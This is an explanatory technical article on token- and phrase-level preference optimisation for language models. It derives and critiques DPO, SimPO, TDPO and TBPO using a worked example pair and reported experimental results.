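# Preference optimisation at the level of tokens and phrases in language models

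## How standard preference training scores a whole response

In preference optimisation, a stage of language model training, a person or another model compares two candidate responses to each prompt and picks the better one. Training then shifts probability towards the preferred response and away from the other. The standard methods score each response as a single unit, even when one word in it caused the preference. Token- and phrase-level variants give some parts of a response more weight than others, ideally the parts that made it better or worse.

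Whole-response methods are still in everyday use. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). The developers of OLMo 3, a fully open family of language models, used a DPO stage to train their Instruct model (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, *GAW-PO*, 2026). Most token-level variants start from the DPO loss and change a few terms in it.

### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these token probabilities. In the notation of Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*,

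$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $T$ its length, $y_t$ the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ everything before that token. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

Developers usually start preference optimisation from a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on good example responses. They keep two copies of this model. Training updates one copy, the policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. The other copy, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays frozen so that developers can measure how far the policy has drifted from it. The training data consist of preference pairs, each with a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$.

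A comparison has no numerical score attached, and the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, supplies one. It gives each response a reward $r$ and sets the probability that people prefer the first response to

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a probability of about 0.73. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding 10 to both rewards leaves it the same.

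The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate reward model to the pairs and then trains the policy to earn a high reward without straying too far:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over next tokens has moved from the reference model's. At a single position it is the sum, over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, of $\pi_\theta(v) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}$. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the policy has moved to 80 and 20 per cent, the divergence is about 0.19. If the two distributions are identical, it is zero. The coefficient $\beta$ (beta) controls how strongly the divergence is penalised. The penalty is needed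 because a reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, and because a policy trained on reward alone can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. For any reward function, the policy $\pi_r$ that solves the problem above multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a known factor:

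$$\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both members of a pair and drops out of the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the reference model:

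$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big( \beta \log \rho(y^+) - \beta \log \rho(y^-) \Big)$$

Here $\rho(y)$ (rho) is the policy's probability for the response $y$ divided by the reference model's. The quantity in the large brackets is the margin, $m$. The margin grows as $\rho$ for the chosen response increases relative to $\rho$ for the rejected one, and the loss falls as the margin grows. Training averages the loss over all pairs.

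SimPO is a popular alternative with no reference model at all. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, score a response by its average log-probability under the policy, and require the chosen response to lead by a target margin $\gamma$ (gamma):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \frac{\beta}{|y^+|} \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|} \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) - \gamma \right)$$

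Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. Beta only scales the reward difference and does not penalise drift from a reference model, so its usual values of 2.0 to 2.5 (with gamma between 0.5 and 1.5) are not comparable with DPO's. Meng and colleagues wanted the reward to match what the model uses to generate text, which is its own probabilities rather than their ratio to a reference model's. They found that after DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

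*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that dropping the reference model also saves 70 to 140 gigabytes of memory for a model with 70 billion parameters, but doing so makes training less stable under aggressive settings. Meng and colleagues, however, measured a low KL divergence in their own runs, which they attribute to small learning rates, varied data and the robustness of the models.

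### The margin as a sum over tokens

DPO looks like a method that knows nothing about tokens, and Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, accordingly describe preference optimisation as something developers do at the level of the response. The loss has a token-level form all the same. Since a response's log-probability is a sum, so is its log-ratio. Define the token log-ratio

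$$a_t = \log \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the policy gives to the token $y_t$ after the prompt and the preceding tokens, and $q_t$ is the probability that the reference model gives to it. The log-ratio is positive where the policy now finds the token more likely than the reference model does, and negative where it finds it less likely. The DPO margin is then exactly

$$m = \beta \left[ \sum_{t} a_t^{+} - \sum_{t} a_t^{-} \right]$$

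DPO's reward for a response is exactly the sum of its per-token log-ratios, so responses of different lengths contribute different numbers of terms to the margin. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) attributes DPO's bias toward long answers to this difference. A long chosen response can get a large reward just because it has many tokens, while a good short one gets too little. SimPO's averaging over tokens is one remedy, but it still counts every token within a response equally.

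The gradient, which is the direction in which training changes the parameters, has the same additive structure:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta \, \sigma(-m) \left[ \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t^+ \mid x, y_{<t}^+) - \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t^- \mid x, y_{<t}^-) \right]$$

Training raises the probability of every chosen token and lowers that of every rejected one, scaling each token's gradient term by the same number, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is computed for the pair of responses as a whole. It is close to 1 when the policy ranks the pair badly wrong and close to 0 when it ranks the pair confidently right, so training concentrates on pairs the policy has not yet learned to rank. Rafailov and colleagues found in 2023 that the model can degenerate without this factor. But the factor contains no information about which tokens made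 a response better or worse. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this uniform scaling the "isotropic scaling assumption". Token-level methods relax the assumption by giving each token's term its own weight. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) keeps the shared factor in the gradient and adds one such weight per position.

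DPO multiplies every token's gradient by the same number, but the gradients themselves differ in size, so some tokens change more than others. Dutulescu and colleagues point out that the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the model's raw output scores has a total magnitude of $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. A token at 99 per cent contributes 0.02 and a token at 10 per cent contributes 1.8. DPO therefore already gives more weight to tokens the model assigns low probability, though these are not necessarily the tokens that decided the preference.

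### A worked pair

In an invented example, an assistant comments on a user's question. The chosen response is "That is a fair question" and the rejected response is "That is a stupid question". The example assumes that each word is one token, beta is 0.1, and some training has already happened.

| Position | Chosen token | Log-ratio | Rejected token | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | That | 0 | That | 0 |
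| 2 | is | 0 | is | 0 |
| 3 | a | 0 | a | 0 |
| 4 | fair | +0.6 | stupid | −2.0 |
| 5 | question | +0.2 | question | −0.2 |
| Sum | | +0.8 | | −2.2 |

A log-ratio of +0.6 means the policy gives "fair" about 1.8 times the probability that the reference model does, and −2.0 means the probability of "stupid" has fallen to about a seventh of its value under the reference model. The margin is 0.1 × (0.8 + 2.2) = 0.3. The loss is −log σ(0.3), or about 0.554, down from the 0.693 at which every pair starts. The shared factor σ(−0.3) is about 0.426, down from 0.5.

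Beta scales the difference between the two sums, which is 3.0 in this example. With beta at 1, the margin would be 3.0 and the loss about 0.05, so the pair would have little further effect on training. With beta at 0.1, the sums would have to differ by 30 to bring the loss as low. A small beta therefore lets the policy move much further from the reference model before a pair stops having much effect.

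The three zeros at the start are only for convenience. If the log-ratio at "a" were +0.5 instead, it would be +0.5 in both sums, because the prompt and the preceding words are identical in both responses, and the subtraction would remove it. The gradient terms cancel in the same way. *TAB-PO* (2026) points out that, in general, only tokens at and after the first difference determine the DPO update, so if SFT left the model with low confidence in a correct shared opening, DPO provides no direct signal to fix it.

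Token weights therefore matter only from "fair" and "stupid" onwards, provided both copies of the opening carry the same weight. Dutulescu and colleagues reduce the weights of rejected tokens and leave every chosen token at 1. With such weights, the opening no longer cancels, and the shared words get a net push towards higher probability. SimPO divides by response length, so a shared opening cancels only if the two responses have the same number of tokens.

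The last row is more troublesome. "Question" appears in both responses, but after different words, so its terms do not cancel. DPO pushes the probability of the word up after "fair" and down after "stupid". The downward push has a multiplier of 0.1 × 0.426, or about 0.043, the same as for "stupid", even though nothing is wrong with the word "question". In a longer response, the acceptable words would far outnumber the objectionable one. A rejected solution to a mathematics problem may contain mostly correct arithmetic, and DPO penalises all of it.

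Shared words after the difference can also make the chosen response less likely. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyses a single DPO step in a simplified model. The probabilities of the tokens before the difference don't change. But when the responses later use the same tokens in similar contexts, their gradients are highly correlated, and the log-probabilities of both responses are likely to fall. The DPO loss can still decrease when this happens, because it depends only on the margin. Sums of −1.0 and −4.0 would give the same margin of 0.3 as the sums in the table, even though the chosen response would be less likely than before training.

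### What the token log-ratios are worth

If the margin is already a sum over tokens, perhaps DPO works out for itself which tokens matter. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, give the theoretical case for this. They describe writing as a sequence of decisions. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action $a_t$ (here a token, no longer a log-ratio) is the next token. Let $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ be the total future reward to expect after writing that token and continuing as well as possible, and let $V^*(s_t)$ be the value of the state before the choice. The best policy under a KL penalty satisfies

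$$\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t)}{\beta}\right)$$

and this allows one to read a language model's raw output scores as Q-values for some reward. A little algebra then gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

Beta times a token's log-ratio equals the token's immediate reward plus the change it makes to the response's value, meaning how well the response is likely to turn out. Summing these terms over a response cancels the intermediate values and leaves only the prompt's value, which is the same for both responses. The result is the ordinary DPO loss, so training is unchanged. The derivation shows that DPO implicitly learns values for tokens, even though it is trained only on judgements of whole responses.

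The theorem does not guarantee that training learns good token-level rewards. It shows that log-ratios can represent any token-level reward, up to adjustments that leave all preferences unchanged, and Rafailov and colleagues say plainly that the training data determine how close the learned values come to the true ones. In the worked pair, changing the log-ratios of "stupid" and "question" from −2.0 and −0.2 to −1.0 and −1.2 keeps their sum at −2.2, so the margin, the loss and the shared factor do not change. No single pair is therefore enough to distinguish these two allocations of blame. That requires a body of data in which "question" also appears in good responses. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026), which builds a method on these log-ratios, accordingly adopts them as a workable convention without claiming that the division among tokens is unique.

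The empirical support in *From r to Q* is a demonstration on a handful of hand-edited examples. In one, Rafailov and colleagues used a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on summaries of Reddit posts. They took a correct summary about a salary negotiation and changed an offer of 38k to 250k and an entry-level position to a management one. The token values marked both errors and few of the other words. The result is striking, but so few examples cannot establish how often the method succeeds, and Rafailov and colleagues call for a large-scale study.

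Other examples are less favourable to DPO. In *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that DPO's token values for a worked arithmetic problem gave high rewards to line breaks and missed the dollar amounts that determined the answer. They offer two explanations. The values depend on the probability the policy assigns to a token, and a model can be confident and wrong. They also depend on the reference model, which adds uncertainty and can produce outliers. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows a response pair in which DPO's values were nearly uniform and marked only some of the wrong tokens. Both papers were promoting a replacement, and a single example is weak evidence either for or against DPO.

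Zhao and colleagues tracked the values across many tokens during training and found limited overlap between the highest-ranked tokens early on and those at the end, so which tokens appear important depends on when the values are measured. They also found that the values fluctuate most where the reference model's prediction of the next token is uncertain, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between fluctuation and uncertainty.

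A good response can also have a negative log-ratio. Averaged over text sampled from the reference model, the log-ratio equals minus the KL divergence between the reference model and the policy, so it is negative whenever the two differ. If SFT used the chosen responses, as is common, Rafailov and colleagues expect even those to lose probability during DPO.

There is also indirect evidence that these values follow wording more closely than meaning. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared DPO-style rewards with those of a conventional reward model, using the same data and six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The DPO-style rewards ranked paraphrased or translated responses less accurately, though they did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. The experiment concerned the ranking of whole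 responses, but a value that shifts under paraphrase is a doubtful guide to which word was at fault. This is a good reason to look for token weights elsewhere, or at least to correct those DPO provides.

### What "controllable" can mean

Papers on token-level training often promise finer control, but the term has different meanings. In some papers, it means control over which tokens carry the training signal. For example, Dutulescu and colleagues use weights that apply only during training, with a developer or a formula deciding that "stupid" should bear more of the penalty than "question".

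Others mean control over how far the policy may drift at each position. Standard DPO uses one beta for the whole response. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (TDPO; Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds KL terms computed token by token. Zhao and colleagues let beta itself vary by position, with a smaller value where the policy should have more freedom. In their loss, a token's weight is the ordinary beta divided by the beta at its position, so lowering beta at a token both lets the policy drift further there and gives the token more weight. In other methods, a developer can set the two separately.

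Most people outside the field take a controllable model to be one that a user can adjust while it writes, for example to make a reply a little warmer or much more formal. Neither of the other kinds of control allows this. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train a small model to continue film reviews favourably. A user who wants lukewarm praise from that model can only change the prompt.

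Adjustment at generation time calls for different machinery, such as the proxy tuning that *From r to Q* connects to DPO. There the system multiplies a base model's probability for each candidate token by the ratio of a tuned model's probability to a reference model's, raised to a power:

$$\pi(a \mid s_t) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s_t) \left( \frac{\pi_{\text{proxy}}(a \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_t)} \right)^{\beta}$$

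An operator can raise or lower the exponent without retraining anything, but the method must run three models to produce each token. Most token- and phrase-level preference methods have no such setting. They let the developer control the training signal, drift, or both, but the user can't adjust the resulting model.

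## Writing the preference loss token by token

DPO's margin is a sum over tokens, but its original derivation treats each response as a single choice. Token-level Direct Preference Optimization (TDPO) starts from the choice of each token instead. Zeng and colleagues developed it after finding that, under DPO on film reviews, the KL divergence from the reference model grew much faster along rejected responses than along chosen ones. They wanted a loss that limits this divergence at every token.

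### Deriving TDPO

The derivation uses the same decision process as Rafailov and colleagues did for DPO, with states $s_t$ and tokens as actions. Each token earns a reward that nobody observes directly. Let $Q_{\text{ref}}(s_t, z)$ be the total reward to expect from writing the token $z$ and then letting the reference model finish the response. The value of the state and the advantage of the token follow from it:

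$$V_{\text{ref}}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[Q_{\text{ref}}(s_t, z)\big], \qquad A_{\text{ref}}(s_t, z) = Q_{\text{ref}}(s_t, z) - V_{\text{ref}}(s_t)$$

The advantage is how much better $z$ is than the reference model's average choice at that point. Suppose the reference model is evenly split between "fair" and "stupid" after "That is a", with expected rewards of 0.8 and 0.2. The value of the state is then 0.5, so the advantage is +0.3 for "fair" and −0.3 for "stupid".

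At each prefix in the training data, TDPO seeks the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta}\big[A_{\text{ref}}(s_t, z)\big] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)$$

Zeng and colleagues took this form from Trust Region Policy Optimization, an older reinforcement learning method. They prove that a policy whose average advantage is at least zero at every prefix earns at least as much total reward as the reference model. The solution resembles DPO's, with one normalising constant per prefix:

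$$\pi^*(z \mid s_t) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s_t)\, e^{\,Q_{\text{ref}}(s_t, z)/\beta}}{Z(s_t)}$$

With $\beta$ at 1, the policy in the example would assign "fair" a probability of about 65 per cent and "stupid" about 35 per cent. Solving for $Q_{\text{ref}}$ gives $\beta$ times the token's log-ratio plus $\beta \log Z(s_t)$. Unlike DPO's normalising constant, $Z(s_t)$ depends on everything written so far, so it does not cancel once the responses diverge.

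The way round this is to work with advantages. Zeng and colleagues take the Bradley-Terry model for whole responses, assume that a response's reward is the sum of its token rewards, and add and subtract the value of every intermediate state. The prompt's value is the same for both responses and drops out, which leaves

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t A_{\text{ref}}(s_t^+, y_t^+) - \sum_t A_{\text{ref}}(s_t^-, y_t^-)\Big)$$

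Since $V_{\text{ref}}$ is an average of $Q_{\text{ref}}$ at a single prefix, both contain the same $\beta \log Z(s_t)$, and subtracting one from the other removes it. With $a_t$ again standing for the token log-ratio, the advantage becomes

$$A_{\text{ref}}(s_t, y_t) = \beta\, a_t + \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)$$

In the example, the log-ratios of "fair" and "stupid" are +0.256 and −0.344. Adding the KL divergence of 0.044 to each recovers their advantages of +0.3 and −0.3.

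Training replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy $\pi_\theta$. Write $K^+$ and $K^-$ for the sums of this KL divergence over all positions of the chosen and the rejected response, and $m$ for DPO's margin. The first version of the loss, TDPO1, is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO1}} = -\log \sigma\big(m - \beta\,(K^- - K^+)\big)$$

The objective uses the usual reverse KL divergence, which weights tokens by the policy's probabilities, but the loss uses the forward KL, which weights them by the reference model's. The forward KL therefore grows very large if the policy gives almost no probability to a token that the reference model often uses. For example, if the reference model gives two tokens 50 per cent each and the policy gives them 99 and 1 per cent, the reverse KL is 0.64 and the forward KL is 1.61. As the policy's probability for the second token approaches zero, the reverse KL levels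 off at 0.69 while the forward KL keeps growing. Zeng and colleagues hoped that using the forward KL would preserve the variety of the model's answers.

Rafailov and colleagues started from the same decision process and preference model but arrived at plain DPO, which has no KL term in its loss. They valued each state by assuming that the best policy writes the rest of the response, while TDPO assumes that the reference model does. DPO therefore targets the best policy overall under the KL penalty, while TDPO targets the best single step away from the reference model at each prefix. TDPO's extra KL term reflects this different target, rather than just a finer measurement of DPO's. *TGDPO* (2025), which presents a later token-level method, describes TDPO as keeping the normalising constant in its loss as the forward KL divergence, and eliminates the constant in its own derivation.

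### TDPO2 and the drift on chosen responses

TDPO1 has an awkward side effect. $K^-$ enters the logit (the number inside $\sigma$) with a minus sign, so training holds back drift along rejected responses. But $K^+$ enters with a plus sign, so the policy can lower the loss by drifting further from the reference model along chosen ones. Zeng and colleagues preferred stability to the faster training this brings, and changed the loss by hand:

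$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO2}} = -\log \sigma\big(m - \alpha\beta\,(K^- - \text{sg}(K^+))\big)$$

The stop-gradient operator, sg, keeps the value of $K^+$ in the loss but treats it as a constant during training. The loss can therefore use the chosen response's drift as a reference for the rejected response's drift without training the policy to increase the chosen response's drift. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the weight of the difference between the two. When $\alpha$ is zero, TDPO2 is the same as DPO. The default is 0.5, because larger values made the reward harder to optimise in the film-review experiment.

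The worked pair from the previous section had a margin of 0.3 with beta at 0.1. Suppose the summed KL is 1.0 for "That is a fair question" and 3.0 for "That is a stupid question". The KL difference is 2.0, which gives 0.2 when multiplied by beta.

| Method | Logit | Loss | Shared gradient factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.426 |
| TDPO1 | 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.475 |
| TDPO2, alpha 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.598 | 0.450 |

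Both versions of TDPO give the pair a smaller logit than DPO does, so the pair gets more weight in the gradient. They also pull the policy back towards the reference model along the rejected response. The stop-gradient doesn't affect the numbers in the table, so TDPO2 with alpha set to 1 would have the same logit and loss as TDPO1, but a different gradient.

Neither version of TDPO singles out "stupid" as the word that makes the rejected response worse. TDPO2 pushes down "stupid" and the "question" after it with the same multiplier, 0.1 × 0.450, or 0.045. The KL term doesn't distinguish "fair" from "stupid" either, because the KL divergence at a position depends only on the text before it, and the two words follow the same text. The gap of 2.0 between the two responses' KL sums therefore comes entirely from the last position, where the policy predicts the word after "fair" or "stupid". The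 KL terms for the shared opening cancel in TDPO1, but in TDPO2 only the rejected response's copy has a gradient, so the loss also keeps the policy near the reference model over the opening. TDPO offers control over how far the policy drifts from the reference model, but targeting the words that make a response worse requires adding token weights.

The PyTorch listing in the TDPO paper's appendix, as printed, applies the log-sigmoid without first summing over positions. This gives a different loss from the paper's formula, so it is safer to implement TDPO from the formula.

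### TDPO in dialogue

The main test used the open model Pythia-2.8B and Anthropic's HH dataset of human preferences for helpful and harmless replies. Zeng and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on the chosen replies, then trained it with each of four losses. One loss, f-DPO, replaces DPO's reverse KL penalty with a forward one. They kept alpha at 0.5, the value they had settled on for film reviews. To measure diversity, they sampled 25 replies per prompt and computed the entropy of the model's predictions, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more options.

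| Method | Accuracy (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| f-DPO, forward KL | 54.71 | 4.708 |
| DPO | 59.43 | 3.196 |
| TDPO1 | 60.08 | 4.727 |
| TDPO2 | 67.33 | 4.915 |

TDPO1, the loss that follows from the derivation, accounts for most of the gain in entropy but improves on DPO's accuracy by only 0.65 points. The other 7.25 points of improvement come with the stop-gradient and alpha, which Zeng and colleagues introduced after the derivation. The theory therefore explains little of the gain in accuracy. It is also unclear what the accuracy measures, since they describe it only as the accuracy of generated responses "relative to chosen completions". They report no error bars.

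Zeng and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a judge. The DPO, TDPO1 and TDPO2 models each won at least half of their comparisons with the dataset's chosen replies. The same models then answered the multi-turn questions in MT-Bench, which cover eight domains, and TDPO2 had a higher win rate than SFT, DPO, TDPO1 and a model trained with conventional reinforcement learning. This is a respectable result for one small model and one training set, but it doesn't show that the advantage holds at larger scale.

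### A preference model for each token

TDPO's objective applies to single tokens, but Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) object in *TokenRatio* that the method still assumes a Bradley-Terry model of whole responses and merely spreads the resulting signal over the token positions. They raise the same objection to TIS-DPO, which takes token weights from auxiliary models.

TDPO's derivation begins with the whole-response model, and Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025) independently confirm this in *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*. They recover TDPO from an ordinary whole-response comparison by changing only the distribution from which DPO measures drift. They replace $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ with a quantity proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-K(y)}$, where $K(y)$ is the summed forward KL. TIS-DPO fits the same scheme with a different replacement for $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y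 \mid x)$.

Whether this is a defect is less obvious. People did compare whole responses, so a whole-response model describes how the data came about. Nguyen and colleagues' worry is that it leaves the quality of each choice along the way implicit, so that small early errors can spread through a long answer even while the loss improves. Their alternative, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), posits a comparison at every position:

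$$P(y_t^+ \succ y_t^- \mid s_t^+, s_t^-) = \sigma\big(S(s_t^+, y_t^+) - S(s_t^-, y_t^-)\big)$$

The score $S$ is $Q_{\text{ref}}$ in the variant TBPO-Q and $A_{\text{ref}}$ in TBPO-A. TBPO uses the same per-token objective as TDPO, so the expressions for $Q_{\text{ref}}$ and $A_{\text{ref}}$ carry over, and each position gets its own logit:

$$m_t = \beta\,\big(a_t^+ - a_t^- - \log w_t\big)$$

The correction $w_t$ is needed because the two tokens follow different prefixes. Terms that depend only on the prefix would cancel if the prefixes were the same, but they don't cancel when one token follows "fair" and the other follows "stupid". In TBPO-Q, $\log w_t$ is $\log Z(s_t^-) - \log Z(s_t^+)$. When the chosen prefix is already the more promising one, this is negative and raises the logit, so that the next token doesn't get credit for an advantage that earlier tokens created. A small neural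 network attached to the language model's last layer learns to predict $\log Z$, and its training doesn't alter the language model. In TBPO-A, $\log w_t$ is the forward KL at the rejected prefix minus the forward KL at the chosen one, which Nguyen and colleagues estimate by sampling.

The correction appears to matter, since fixing $w_t$ at 1 on Llama 3 8B lowered the average over six general benchmarks from about 70.4 to 68.4, still above TDPO's 67.9. The extra computation also adds fairly little time. On four H100 GPUs, DPO took 1 hour 52 minutes, TDPO 2 hours 29, TBPO-A 2 hours 38 and TBPO-Q 2 hours 52. TIS-DPO took 5 hours 40 because it has to train its auxiliary models first.

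TBPO computes a loss from each $m_t$ and averages over positions. With the familiar $-\log\sigma(m_t)$, this would be DPO applied position by position. Nguyen and colleagues generalise it with Bregman divergences, a family of measures for fitting one ratio of probabilities to another. At their default settings, taken as a limit, the loss at a position works out as

$$\ell(m_t) = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(e^{-m_t} - m_t - 1\big)$$

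TBPO weights the update at each position by $(1 + e^{-m_t})/4$. This weight starts at 0.5 and falls towards 0.25 as the logit $m_t$ grows, whereas DPO's falls from 0.5 towards zero. TBPO therefore keeps updating the policy on comparisons it already gets right. In the experiments, a single pass through the data at a low learning rate limited this effect.

In the worked pair, "fair" and "stupid" share a prefix, so their correction is zero and their logit is 0.1 × 2.6, or 0.26. The two instances of "question" have log-ratios of +0.2 and −0.2, and the entire KL gap of 2.0 occurs at their position. In TBPO-A their logit is 0.1 × (0.4 − 2.0), or −0.16. The two logits add up to 0.1, which is TDPO1's logit, and this equality always holds for responses of equal length. TBPO-A and TDPO1 contain the same quantities, but TDPO1 adds them up before computing the loss, while TBPO-A computes a loss for each.

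TBPO gives positions separate multipliers, but it does not concentrate training on the words that decided the preference. The push is about 0.44 on "fair" and "stupid", and about 0.54 on the two instances of "question". With the correction fixed at 1, the push on "question" would still be larger, at 0.49. Once training has separated the words that matter, TBPO pushes less on them and more on words that have hardly moved.

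### What the optimality theorem assumes

The main theoretical claim for TBPO is that minimising its loss gives the optimal policy for the per-token objective. As in TDPO, "optimal" means only the best next step if the reference model were to write everything after it.

The proof assumes a model flexible enough to represent any policy, and data in which every possible pair of prefixes has some chance of appearing. These assumptions are routine in such theorems, though a real dataset contains almost none of the possible prefixes. The more serious assumption is that the token-level model is true. It can't be checked directly against the data, because raters never say whether they prefer "question" after "fair" to "question" after "stupid".

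Nguyen and colleagues also assume that the probability of preferring one partial response to another is the product of the probabilities at each position. If two ten-token responses are equally good throughout, the probability at each position is one half, so the rule gives each response a 1 in 1,024 chance of being preferred to the other. Those two chances should add up to one. The theorem doesn't need this rule, because its proof requires only that the odds multiply, and they do so consistently. But the product rule is part of the argument that turns the theoretical loss into one computable from whole-response labels. The resulting loss treats every token of the preferred response as the winner of its comparison.

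### Can tokens at the same position be compared?

Comparing tokens by position is sound where two responses first diverge, since "fair" and "stupid" are alternatives in the same sentence. After that, position doesn't reliably show which tokens correspond. If the rejected response were "That is such a stupid question", TBPO would compare "a" with "such", "fair" with "a", and "question" with "stupid".

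Pairing tokens by position is less damaging than it looks, because training pushes chosen tokens up and rejected tokens down whatever they are paired with. The pairing affects only the size of the push, since the two tokens at a position share a multiplier. All multipliers are equal when training begins, apart from any initial error in TBPO-Q's estimate of the correction.

Cutting the responses to equal length can do more harm. TBPO averages over the first $T$ positions, where $T$ is the length of the shorter response, so the rest of the longer one is left out of the loss. Suppose the chosen response is "That is a fair question" and the rejected one is "That is a fair question, you fool". The insult comes after the cut. At most, if the marker that ends a response counts as a token, the loss compares stopping with writing a comma. However, the cut also makes both responses contribute the same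 number of terms, which removes one source of DPO's bias towards long answers.

Another problem is what the scores mean. In TBPO-A, a token's score is its advantage over the reference model's usual choice at that point. "Question" is an ordinary word after either "fair" or "stupid", so its advantage should be near zero in both places and the model should give each side a 50% chance of winning. The training label still counts the chosen side as the winner, which conflicts with the model's prediction at every position where both tokens are ordinary. To offset this, TBPO, like DPO, relies on other pairs in which the word falls on the winning and losing sides about equally often. TBPO-Q is easier to defend if the reward arrives only at the end of a response, because its score is then a forecast of how the whole response will turn out. If rewards are given token by token, $Q_{\text{ref}}$ at "question"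 leaves out the low reward already given for "stupid".

Some evidence suggests that discarding the end of a response is often harmless. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on truncated pairs and had GPT-4o compare its answers with a baseline model's. The length-adjusted win rate was 24.90 per cent with full responses, 25.19 with the first half and 24.85 with the first 40 per cent. With only the first quarter, it dropped to 21.13, slightly below the model's 21.45 before training. Reward models trained on UltraFeedback, which also supplied TBPO's training prompts, showed the same pattern, with an accuracy of 0.88 for full responses, 0.8825 for half and 0.705 for a tenth.

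These results support TBPO only in part. DPO on full responses had raised the win rate by 3.45 points, so any effect of truncation would be hard to detect. Qi and colleagues also cut both responses by the same share. Given responses of 100 and 400 tokens, cutting by half keeps 50 and 200, whereas TBPO keeps 100 of each and discards three quarters of the longer response. They also warn that training on truncated responses may improve scores while moving models away from what people value. Averages over general chat are also weak evidence about tasks such as calculation, where the decisive token tends to come late, in the final answer.

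Nguyen and colleagues anticipate part of the criticism, conceding that a naive split into token comparisons could favour choices that look good locally but make the whole response worse. They reply that TBPO compares tokens given everything written before them, and that $w_t$ keeps the loss from attributing a difference between the prefixes to a single step. They describe the method as a "principled subsequence-level surrogate" for whole-response preferences, and do not claim that better local choices always add up to a better response. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that TBPO ignores context, but it doesn't answer the objection about length, because no correction at the first $T$ positions can restore tokens that the loss leaves out. The method held up fairly well when they swapped 10 per cent of the labels, but they acknowledge that extreme response lengths still need study.

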